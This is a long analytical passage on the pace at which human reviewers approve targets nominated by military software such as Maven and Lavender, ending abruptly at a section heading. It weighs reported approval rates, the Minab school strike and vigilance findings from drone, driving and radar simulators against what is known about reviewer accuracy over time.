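The best-known figure for how fast one person can approve targets concerns the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes a Palantir platform that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. A user can select a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order a strike. In a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, a targeting officer estimated that one person could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it.

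The officer's figure is an estimate of what a person could do, not a rate recorded during an operation. The phrase "sign off" suggests that it counts only approvals. If a reviewer rejected one nomination for every four approved, 80 approvals an hour would take 100 decisions, or about 1.7 a minute.

Other claims about Maven's speed are about delay. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency that supplied Maven's image recognition, told a conference that in an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The shorter time doesn't show how busy anyone was, because a cell that takes ten minutes over each target could be handling one at a time or fifty at once.

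According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also says that Maven as a whole could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book for a fivefold gain in speed from language models, so the higher figure may rest on that one estimate. That figure describes the software's capacity, and the load on each reviewer depends on staffing. Reviewing 5,000 nominations a day would take eight people working eight-hour shifts at 80 nominations an hour each, or 21 people at 30 an hour.

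### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. A +972 Magazine investigation (2024) described it using accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Only one of them, whom the magazine calls B., gave the figure of 20 seconds per target. Common Dreams quotes B. as saying he did "dozens of them every day" and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

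At 20 seconds each, B. would review three nominations a minute when working without a pause. If "dozens" meant 60 a day, the reviews would take 20 minutes in total, or one every eight minutes if spread evenly over an eight-hour day. It is unclear from B.'s account whether the names came in a batch or one by one, so three a minute is the pace during a burst of reviewing and may not reflect the whole shift.

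The Israeli military describes the review differently, saying in a statement quoted by The Conversation that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be true, because the military was stating a requirement and B. was describing what he did.

Lavender generated nominations for about 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This may be true of a thorough review, but it can't be true of B.'s 20-second review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point if the military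 had employed enough analysts to examine each name further.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The U.S. Army's figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) writes that Army leaders hope firing units will make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". The more familiar wording, "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", comes from an Army Times article about that study, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Whitworth repeated the goal on the record in 2025, in words so close to Probasco's that his speech is probably not independent evidence for it.

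The goal does at least include dismissed targets, so it measures review, but it doesn't specify the number of reviewers. Probasco says that about 20 people in an exercise matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would make one every 72 seconds, or 0.8 a minute. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds per decision. A single person making all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each, about as long as the airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' trial spent on an X-ray of a bag. That is about 17 decisions a minute, still below the 24 a minute that vigilance researchers count as fast.

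The exercise's hundredfold cut in staff could have come mostly from less clerical work, but some of it might have come from less time for judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven programme, as saying that before such software people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% collecting it. If that was true of the cell in Iraq, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as about 60 people working on it full time. Twenty people matching their output would then have had a third as much time to analyse each target, unless the software did some of the analysis for them. This is only a rough guide, because Cukor's percentages were an offhand remark and the two cells may have done different work.

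### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, a total that NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) attributes to both countries' forces combined. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, the 38th day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same total (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*).

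These official counts average one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every 4.2 minutes over the 38 days, for the whole force. They don't show how fast reviewers worked, because nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets, how many nominations they rejected or when they did the work. Caine told reporters that planners had refined this set of targets over "months and in some cases years", The Sentinel reported. Officials also say that the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise the list. If ten people split a last check of 1,000 targets, each would see one about every five minutes over eight hours, or one every 36 seconds over one hour.

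Caine's total includes 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air. Nobody could have decided on those targets months in advance, so they are probably better evidence about live review. They averaged one every 14 minutes across the force, but many could have arrived at once in a busy hour.

### Below the laboratory range

Only the Maven estimate and B.'s account give a pace for one person.

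| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts | Per person per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour without Maven | One officer's estimate | Targets one person signs off | 0.5 |
| 80 an hour with Maven | The same officer's estimate | Targets one person signs off | 1.3 |
| 20 seconds each with Lavender | One anonymous officer | Names one person reviews | 3 while reviewing |
| 1,000 an hour | Army goal | Decisions by a unit of unstated size | 0.8 if 20 people share them |
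| 37,000 people marked by Lavender | Anonymous officers | Nominations generated | Unknown |
| 1,000 in 24 hours, 13,000 in 38 days | Official counts | Targets struck | Unknown |

The known rates for individuals are well below the line of 24 a minute, and below the range of 5 to 60 a minute that See and colleagues plotted in their 1995 meta-analysis. Applying the laboratory relation to these rates therefore requires extrapolating, and the answer depends on the method used. In the class of task where speed did most harm, the predicted loss grew from near 0 at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. If the relation stayed linear at lower rates, going from 30 to 80 nominations an hour would change the effect by less than 0.02, which no study could detect.

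But perhaps the ratio between the two rates matters more than the difference. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell when the rate doubled, and Maven supposedly raises the rate by a factor of 2.7. A curve based on ratios would put the change at about 0.4. Extended to rates this low, though, the same curve implies that reviewers at both rates get better as the shift goes on, which is hard to believe.

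Airport screeners' hit rates fell over time even though items arrived at a pace far below the laboratory threshold, which is another reason not to treat these low nomination rates as safe.

### Many looks and many boxes

Someone who thinks the laboratory findings apply could object that the rate should count each thing a reviewer looks at, rather than each nomination. To judge one target, a reviewer might look at the vehicle, the road, the nearby houses, an older image and a list of protected sites. Twenty such looks in 45 seconds would be about 27 a minute, just over the laboratory threshold.

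Counting each look as an event makes the work sound more like a vigilance task than it is. Laboratory rates count the items shown, even though people in experiments may also look at an item more than once. The 20 looks all inform one decision, and the reviewer chooses their order and can go back, so they aren't 20 separate chances to catch a signal. The objection does show that two jobs with the same event rate can require very different amounts of work, which is a problem for applying a single threshold to both.

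According to CSIS, Maven's image recognition finds possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around each, while human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. A drone flying over a busy junction could easily pass 30 vehicles in a minute. If the software boxed them all, the analyst would have to check 30 labels a minute, which is above the laboratory threshold, and each label would disappear as the drone moved on. An analyst who acted only on wrong labels would be doing a task close to Mackworth's clock test. No public source gives the number of boxes per minute or specifies whether the analyst has to respond to each one.

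The analyst who first checks automated nominations and the officer who later approves strikes may be different people working at very different speeds. A fast stream could then make the analyst more likely to miss bad nominations, even if the officer saw only a few targets an hour.

### Who sets the pace

Most vigilance experiments use machine-paced work, in which items appear and disappear on a fixed schedule whatever the observer does. In self-paced work, the person moves to the next item after finishing the last. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes operators clicking through a list in Maven to approve or disapprove targets, which sounds self-paced. The officer's figure of 80 an hour would then measure how fast a person can work, and the software might deliver nominations at a different rate.

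A reviewer can work comfortably at their own pace only while nominations arrive more slowly than the reviewer can decide on them. Suppose each decision takes 45 seconds on average, so the reviewer can handle 80 nominations an hour. If 100 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 20 an hour, and a twelve-hour shift ends with a backlog of 240, which would take three hours to clear. The reviewer would have to spend less time on each nomination or pass some to someone else.

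Pressure builds before the stream reaches that limit, because nominations come in bunches. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, and gives

average time from arrival to decision = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

| Nominations an hour | Share of time busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
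| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 7.5 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 15 minutes |

Raising the rate from 60 to 76 nominations an hour increases the stream by about a quarter but makes the average delay five times as long. The delay may not matter for a fixed building, but a mobile launcher can drive away in 15 minutes, so the reviewer has a reason to hurry. A deadline for each nomination makes the work partly machine-paced, even if the image stays on the screen until the reviewer clicks.

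### Less time for each nomination

A reviewer who hurries may make more mistakes from the first nomination onwards, an effect psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. It does not depend on performance declining over the shift, so rest does not help a reviewer who has 20 seconds to make a judgment that takes two minutes.

A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose each second of looking provides a new piece of evidence with its own random error. The evidence then grows in proportion to time, while the error grows only with the square root of time, so d' rises with the square root of time. Suppose also that a reviewer has a d' of 2 after two minutes and no bias toward approving or rejecting.

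| Time per nomination | d' | Invalid nominations approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2.0 | 16 |
| 45 seconds | 1.2 | 27 |
| 20 seconds | 0.8 | 34 |

Under this model, going from the officer's pace without Maven to his pace with it would do more harm than a 20% loss of d', which Swets considered typical of a vigilance decrement. That loss raised the same count only from 16 to 21.

The model probably overstates how much accuracy people lose by speeding up when they have plenty of time. The English mammogram readers went from 74 to 55 seconds per case over a session. The square-root rule predicts that this would lower their d' by 14%, but their d' didn't fall, so they may have started with more time than they needed. An image also contains limited evidence, so looking at a blurred one for a second minute may add nothing to the first.

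The officer's estimate also doesn't show how the two minutes were spent. CSIS quotes a Pentagon official who said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If Maven saves 75 seconds of copying and searching, the reviewer could have as long as before to judge the target. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, while Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. Neither reports accuracy at the two speeds, so the question remains open.

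In B.'s account, the problem was what he checked. He said that at some point he and his colleagues stopped looking for other errors and confirmed only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. A reviewer can do this almost perfectly in a few seconds. But a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant would pass every time, so B.'s d' for that kind of error was about zero, as it would have been for a fresh reviewer making the same check.

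### The Minab school

On the first day of the Iran campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. The full report was still unpublished in October, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the review therefore comes from anonymous officials.

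The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as one. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. It then went through the usual stages of assessment, but nobody from the teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. Those reviews were routine but not compulsory, and Central Command had cut its own team from ten people to one.

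People had also missed or passed over earlier chances to correct the record. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Senator Kaine's office (2026) complained in a letter to the Defense Secretary that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. CNN's sources say that the software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

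None of this is evidence of a vigilance decrement. The only published figure for speed is that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to "several minutes". That figure measures how long the lists took to prepare, not how long anyone looked at the school. There is no public record of how many targets the reviewers had already checked or how long they had been on duty. Commanders who set aside a warning to save time have noticed it, so their decision wasn't a failure of detection.

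Haste is a more plausible cause than fading attention, because the schedule may not have left time to re-verify a site. But the error had already gone uncorrected in the database for years before there was any time pressure.

Whether a careful reviewer could have caught the error depends partly on the satellite image. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2017 and 2018, which already showed new walls, a football pitch and play markings. If the officials' image lacked these features, even a rested reviewer with an hour to study it would have seen nothing wrong. If the features were visible, someone either overlooked them or never opened the image, and it would matter a good deal how much time that person had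 and how many targets they had already reviewed.

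## Simulated drone operation and weapon release

No armed force has published records that would show whether reviewers get worse over a shift, so simulators provide the closest evidence. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations in a simulator and count how many of them people catch, and the task is more like targeting than watching a clock hand is. But most participants were students, and most experiments varied something other than the rate of nominations.

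### Two hours of strike decisions

Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory ran the experiment that most closely resembled nomination review. In it, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. When a drone passed a target location, a photograph joined a queue on the student's screen. Each photograph showed two to seven tanks, some hostile and some friendly, and the two kinds differed slightly in their proportions and gun barrel length. Software drew red boxes around the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended either "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize". The student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or switch to the other option before the image expired.

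The students faced a strike decision about once every two minutes, or seven to nine in each 15-minute block. That is about 30 an hour, the same pace the targeting officer gave for work without Maven. About as often, the students also had to count green diamonds among other shapes on a map image, and they had smaller tasks such as answering chat messages. In total, they had about two tasks a minute, which the researchers meant to be a light load.

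The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. In a typical block, the first group saw about one wrong recommendation on a strike and the second group saw about three.

The table shows how much accuracy changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

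| Minutes | Strikes, 86.7% software | Strikes, 60% software | Counting, 86.7% software | Counting, 60% software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 | −0.49* | −0.95* |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37* | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* | −0.81* | −1.05* |
| 60–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* | −0.07 | −0.40* |
| 75–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* | 0.18 | −0.39* |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28* | 0.11 |

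With the less reliable software, accuracy on strike decisions held up for 45 minutes, stayed below its starting level for an hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, accuracy dipped early, recovered, and then dropped again for only half an hour. The main loss came much later than the usual laboratory decline, most of which occurs in the first 30 minutes, so a half-hour version of the experiment would have missed it.

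Some of the change in scores between blocks may come from the images rather than the students. Both groups got worse at counting diamonds in the second and fourth blocks and better in the third. On strike decisions, both were down about one standard deviation in the sixth block. Attention is unlikely to fade and return at the same times in two separate groups, but a batch of difficult images would produce this pattern if everyone saw the images in the same order. The large drop in the seventh block is harder to explain this way, because it was far bigger in the group with unreliable software. Even that drop may partly reflect changes in the software's accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge varied a little between blocks. One extra wrong recommendation among eight would change that accuracy by 12 percentage points.

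The students recovered at the end without having rested. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes, so they knew the session was almost over. They had probably been making less effort than they could until then, although the researchers also suggest that extra motivation made up for mental resources that were still low. A reviewer on a twelve-hour shift would get this boost only near the end of the shift.

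The students' ratings also suggest boredom more than overload. On a scale from 0 to 100, their workload ratings averaged 32 with the reliable software and 40 with the unreliable software. Their engagement with the task fell sharply over the two hours, but their distress did not rise.

They also let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, though the trend was uneven and the software's reliability did not affect it.

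The students confirmed the reliable software's strike recommendations far more often than the unreliable software's. Both groups confirmed fewer recommendations as time passed, and the number fell faster with the unreliable software. At first they confirmed more than the software's accuracy justified, but by the end they confirmed fewer than it justified. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by relying on the software. They now suspect that tired students stopped judging its advice because doing so felt like an extra task.

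### Accuracy and reliance together

The fall in accuracy does not show whether the students lost sensitivity or changed their criterion. In this section's drone simulations, the signal is a wrong recommendation, so a hit means overriding a wrong recommendation and a false alarm means overriding a right one. If the software makes 100 recommendations and 40 are wrong, three different changes could lower a student's accuracy from 84% to 76%.

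| | d' | Wrong recommendations overridden, of 40 | Right recommendations overridden, of 60 | Accuracy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 34 | 10 | 84% | 56% |
| Less able to tell right from wrong | 1.4 | 30 | 14 | 76% | 56% |
| More reluctant to override | 2 | 17 | 1 | 76% | 82% |
| Readier to override | 2 | 38 | 22 | 76% | 40% |

Accuracy is the same in the last three rows, but reliance, the share of recommendations confirmed, is not. With two buttons, a student can be right by confirming a right recommendation or by overriding a wrong one. The confirmations include right recommendations and the wrong ones that the student failed to catch. Adding and subtracting the two measures therefore gives both rates:

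hit rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − reliance) ÷ (2 × share of recommendations that are wrong)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (accuracy + reliance − share wrong) ÷ (2 × share right)

Midway through the two-hour session, accuracy on strike decisions and reliance on the software were both lower than at the start. The second formula implies that the students must have been overriding more of the right recommendations. In the last block, accuracy was back to its starting level but reliance was still low, so the students must have been overriding more of both the wrong recommendations (hits) and the right ones (false alarms) than at the start. By contrast, people watching for signals in laboratory studies usually report fewer of them as time passes.

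This reasoning assumes that the software was equally accurate in every block and that expired images did not count in either percentage. If they did count, some of the fall in both measures would be due to neglect. The measures also combine two kinds of wrong recommendation, so a student who overrode the software more often may have stopped more bad strikes, authorised more of them, or both.

Calculating d' for each student would not have answered the question, because with the reliable software, a student's hit rate in one block would usually depend on a single wrong recommendation.

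### The same simulator under a heavier load

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, gave 101 students the same two main tasks for one hour, with software that was right 80% of the time. Students had either 6 or 14 tasks a minute in total. Lin (2017) explains in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* that only the other tasks changed in frequency, so strike decisions and diamond counts came equally often under both loads.

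Average accuracy on the two main tasks was 80.9% under the lighter load and 77.1% under the heavier one. Neglect more than doubled under the heavier load. Performance seemed to drop more on strike decisions than on counting, though that difference could be due to chance. Students under the heavier load confirmed fewer of the software's strike recommendations, although Lin and colleagues had predicted that overloaded people would rely on the software more because it was fairly accurate. Conscientious students were especially likely to override it when busy, apparently because they wanted to take charge.

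On strike decisions, the students were right 75.7% of the time on average. Confirming every recommendation without looking would have been right 80% of the time, so by that measure human review made the decisions slightly worse. The students confirmed 72.9% of recommendations, and the two formulas then give a hit rate of about 57% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Of every 100 recommendations, they would have corrected about 11 of the 20 wrong ones and overturned about 16 of the 80 right ones. Whether this is worth it depends on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target, which a simple accuracy score ignores. These figures are rough because they leave out images that nobody answered.

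The experiment shows that people judge nominations less well when they have more other work to do. It can't show what happens when nominations come faster, because their rate never changed. Comparing the hour-long experiment with the two-hour one doesn't isolate the effect of rate, since the two also differ in length and in the accuracy of the software. The published results for the hour-long experiment are averages over the whole hour, so they don't show whether the busier students' performance declined more steeply over time. The effect of extra work could still matter in a targeting cell, where twice as many nominations might also bring twice as many messages and queries.

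About half of the students worked under a consent rule and the others under a veto rule. Students under the veto rule followed the software's recommendations slightly more often (75.6%, against 72.8%) and left more images unopened. The differences were small, but leaving an image unopened is most dangerous under a veto rule, because the recommendation goes through by default.

### Detecting a threat and acting on it

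In a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues, people watched for warnings of threats during a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes, and their detections fell as time passed. In a 2007 follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, people could use the mouse to destroy the threats to the drone that they detected, and detections no longer fell over time.

Having something to do after a detection may not be enough to keep people engaged. In *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002), an earlier conference version of the first experiment, each detection led to a manual search for the target. If the 2005 participants also had that task, action alone did not prevent the decline. Destroying the threat may have mattered because it ended the danger and showed people that their detection had worked.

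Nomination reviewers see the results of their decisions less often. They may watch the strike on video after approving a good nomination, but rejecting a bad one prevents a strike, and they may never learn whether the nomination was really bad. If visible results keep people alert, they would probably keep reviewers more alert to valid targets than to invalid ones.

Display design also mattered. Gunn and colleagues found that people detected more threats with a sensory display, where a warning appears as a physical change, than when they had to work it out from symbols.

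### Twice as many hazards to judge

Researchers at Texas Tech University varied the event rate directly in a driving simulator. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly young students, sat for 40 minutes in a car that steered itself down a foggy road at 60 miles an hour. Other cars waited at intersections, each visible for about a third of a second. If a waiting car stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, the driver had to press a button, because the automation could not detect it.

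Waiting cars appeared 15 or 30 times a minute. At both rates 5.33% of them were dangerous, so doubling the rate also doubled the number of signals, as in Parasuraman's first experiment. The researchers also varied whether the cars alternated between the two sides of the road or appeared on either side at random.

Drivers detected a smaller share of the dangerous cars at the faster rate. Detections also fell over time, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. The drop was largest, at 20%, when cars came at the faster rate and on unpredictable sides, and smallest, at 6%, when they came at the slower rate and on predictable sides. However, the interaction between event rate and time was not significant, so the results do not establish that the faster rate made the decline steeper. Loeb and Binford's clock watchers showed the same pattern.

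The researchers concluded that drivers lost sensitivity, both over time and at the faster rate. This conclusion is less certain because they measured sensitivity with A', which can also fall when people become more cautious. The drivers became more cautious over time and were more cautious at the faster rate. About 11% of the false-alarm scores were zero, which makes it harder to separate the loss of sensitivity from the increase in caution.

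Part of the growing caution may come from the practice drive, in which 10% of the cars were dangerous, nearly twice the share in the real drive. That would fit Craig's account of probability matching, but it would not explain why drivers were more cautious at the faster rate, since the share of dangerous cars was the same at both rates. Speed apparently affected the criterion in some other way, perhaps because drivers with less time between cars were less willing to commit themselves.

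Drivers at the faster pace rated the work no more demanding than drivers at the slower pace did. If reviewers are equally unaware of the effect, a targeting cell could not rely on them to report when nominations are arriving too fast.

Even the slow rate was several times the fastest known pace for a nomination reviewer, and a third of a second is far less time than any reviewer gets. The result is therefore more applicable to an analyst checking the boxes drawn on video than to an officer approving strikes.

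### More aircraft on the screen

A faster tool may show a reviewer more possible targets at once. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, tested this kind of load for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration. Forty-eight male students watched a simulated air traffic radar for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on the screen. Ten times in each half-hour, the altitude beside one aircraft changed to 999, and the student had to press a button and mark the aircraft with a light pen.

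Students took an average of 2.5 seconds to notice the change with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed down over the session. Their quickest responses stayed about the same, but their slowest rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last. Thackray and colleagues attributed the slowdown to more frequent lapses of attention, because a general loss of efficiency should have slowed the quickest responses too.

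The students missed only one of 1,920 signals in total, because each signal stayed on the screen for up to a minute. Lapses therefore delayed responses but caused almost no misses. With the 20-second limit from the drone simulation, many of the slowest responses would have come too late.

The radar updated each aircraft every six seconds, so students with 16 aircraft saw 160 updates a minute and those with 4 saw 40. Even 40 is well over the 24 events a minute that vigilance researchers call fast, yet students with 4 or 8 aircraft showed no decline. Counting screen updates as events would therefore wrongly predict a decline for these students. The signal was also very easy to recognise, unlike a friendly tank with a slightly shorter gun.

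Other experiments with crowded displays have produced conflicting results. In 1966 Howell, Johnston and Goldstein had people watch for symbols that appeared or disappeared. With 32 symbols and infrequent changes, average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. Roughly doubling the number of changes eliminated this slowdown, which fits Jerison and Pickett's idea that people stop looking when they seldom find anything. But in one of the experiments by Adams and colleagues, responses to a display with 36 symbols slowed by only about a second over three hours. Thackray and colleagues could not explain the difference.

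With real drone video, more feeds seem to lead to more false reports. *Multi-Aircraft Video* (Plantz, Warfield and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2007 experiment in which people searched one, two or four videos for targets such as trucks and shelters. Participants found about as many targets with four videos as with one, but they marked more objects that were not targets. In a targeting cell, that error could put a harmless vehicle on the target list.

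Plantz and colleagues had 16 employees of an Air Force base look for targets in one video or four at a time. They found 78% of the targets with one video and 68% with four. This drop may not be due to the number of videos, because the footage also differed between the two conditions. Each trial lasted only five minutes, too short to reveal a decline over a shift.

Researchers still often define load by the number of aircraft. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a desktop simulation in which operators shared control of several remotely piloted aircraft, and the number of aircraft set the load. Doubling an operator's drones might double the nominations, but the operator would also have twice as many vehicles to coordinate.

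### Soldiers at two event rates

In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, U.S. Army researchers Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested 22 soldiers, none of them drone operators, in a drone simulator with a tablet showing a map of friendly and hostile symbols. The soldiers pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. Each worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between sessions. The main result was that performance declined over half-hour periods at the slow rate.

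At 4 events a minute, the soldiers' accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, then stayed near 80%. At 19 a minute, it averaged about 91% and showed no significant decline. The faster stream appears to have kept the soldiers alert.

The evidence that the two rates affected accuracy differently is weak. Kelley and colleagues found no significant effects on accuracy when they analyzed both rates together, so they analyzed each rate separately. Finding a significant decline at only one rate does not show that the rates differ. In a second session on another day, accuracy fell at the fast rate as well. Some soldiers in that session had an extra tracking task or a bright light meant to keep them alert, but the groups were too small to show whether either helped.

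The response times add to the doubt. The Army report describes responses as slower at the low rate, but it gives averages of 1.05 seconds at the low rate and 1.45 at the high rate, so either the wording or the figures must be wrong. The soldiers had also gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, which may have made a slow task harder for regular coffee drinkers.

Even if the faster stream did improve accuracy, it would not have reduced the number of mistakes. A soldier with 60 events in 15 minutes and 80% accuracy gets 12 wrong, while a soldier with 285 events and 91% accuracy gets about 26 wrong. A targeting cell's error rate could therefore fall while more bad nominations got through.

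The soldiers seemed to do better at the faster of two rates, while the drivers did worse. Both results could be right if people work best at a moderate pace, since the soldiers' faster rate of 19 events a minute is close to the drivers' slower rate of 15. But the tasks differ too much to show what such a pace would be, and the drivers had only a moment to see each car. The known rates for nomination review are below even the soldiers' slower rate. At such low rates, a faster stream might help reviewers until they run short of time for each decision.

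### Four hours with little to do

Some drone simulations study the opposite condition, in which operators have little to do. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on, even though their reaction times generally got shorter.

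Some participants performed well despite being distracted. The best performer paid at least partial attention to the display for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% lower, because he switched back often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

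This strategy would fail if nominations expired after 20 seconds, because a reviewer who looked away for half a minute could miss one. A slow stream with short deadlines may therefore be worse than a somewhat faster one, since reviewers have reason to look away and no time to catch what they missed.

### Pace and results compared

Only the driving experiment and the soldiers' experiment varied how quickly the judgments themselves arrived. The figures below are rates of different things, so a simple ranking by speed would mislead.

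| Experiment | Event rate | Duration | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike decisions with four drones | 0.5 strike decisions a minute; about 2 tasks of all kinds | 2 hours | 131 students | Accuracy, reliance, neglect | Strike accuracy fell later in the session and then recovered; the loss was larger with unreliable software; reliance fell |
| Lin and colleagues | 6 or 14 tasks of all kinds a minute; strike decisions equally frequent | 1 hour | 101 students | Accuracy, reliance, neglect | Heavier load lowered accuracy and raised neglect; reliance on strike advice fell |
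| Partly automated car | 15 or 30 waiting cars a minute | 40 minutes | 60 drivers | Hits, false alarms, A' | Fewer hits at the faster rate; no reliable sign of a steeper decline |
| Thackray and colleagues | 20 signals an hour among 4, 8 or 16 aircraft | 2 hours | 48 students | Response time | Responses slowed over time only with 16 aircraft; almost no misses |
| Plantz and colleagues | One or four videos at once | 5-minute trials | 16 Air Force base employees | Targets found, false alarms | 78% found with one video, 68% with four, but in different footage |
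| Kelley and colleagues | 4 or 19 events a minute | 2 hours at each rate | 22 soldiers | Accuracy, response time | Accuracy fell at the slow rate; at the fast rate it fell only in the second session |
| Cummings and colleagues | One required action every 10, 20 or 30 minutes | 4 hours | Volunteers in a simulator | Attention, reaction time, overall score | Distracted almost half the time; some distracted people still scored well |

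## Rare invalid nominations and reliance on the machine

In the drone simulations, the software was wrong on 13% to 40% of strike decisions, so students saw bad recommendations often. Better software would make them rare, but people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect can appear without a fast stream or a long watch, so it could lead a reviewer to approve bad nominations even at the start of a quiet shift.

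### Weapons in luggage

Laboratory searches usually have a target in half of the displays, but only about 0.3% of routine mammograms show a cancer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, therefore compared common and rare targets in an artificial search task. Rarity made people much less accurate. When only 1% of displays had a target, people on average answered "nothing there" faster than they found a target, which is highly unusual in this kind of search.

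That task produced too few false alarms to show whether people had lost sensitivity, so in 2007 Wolfe's group used a harder one with simulated X-rays of luggage. *Vigilance decrement*, a slide presentation by Cain, illustrates the idea with 20 bags containing guns or knives in a stack of either 40 or 1,000. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags had one, and over 40% when 2% did. They raised fewer false alarms when weapons were rarer, and d', the measure of sensitivity, did not change significantly.

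If the volunteers had a d' of 2 throughout, their false alarms would have fallen from about 12% to 4%, and c would have risen from about 0.2 to 0.7. That shift is large, but smaller than the one that would minimize total errors. At 2% prevalence, an observer with the same d' would make the fewest errors by catching only 17% of the weapons. The volunteers' misses are alarming because a missed gun is much worse than a needless bag search.

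*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays in view. For that reason, this research is closer to nomination review than most vigilance experiments are.

### Criterion and sensitivity

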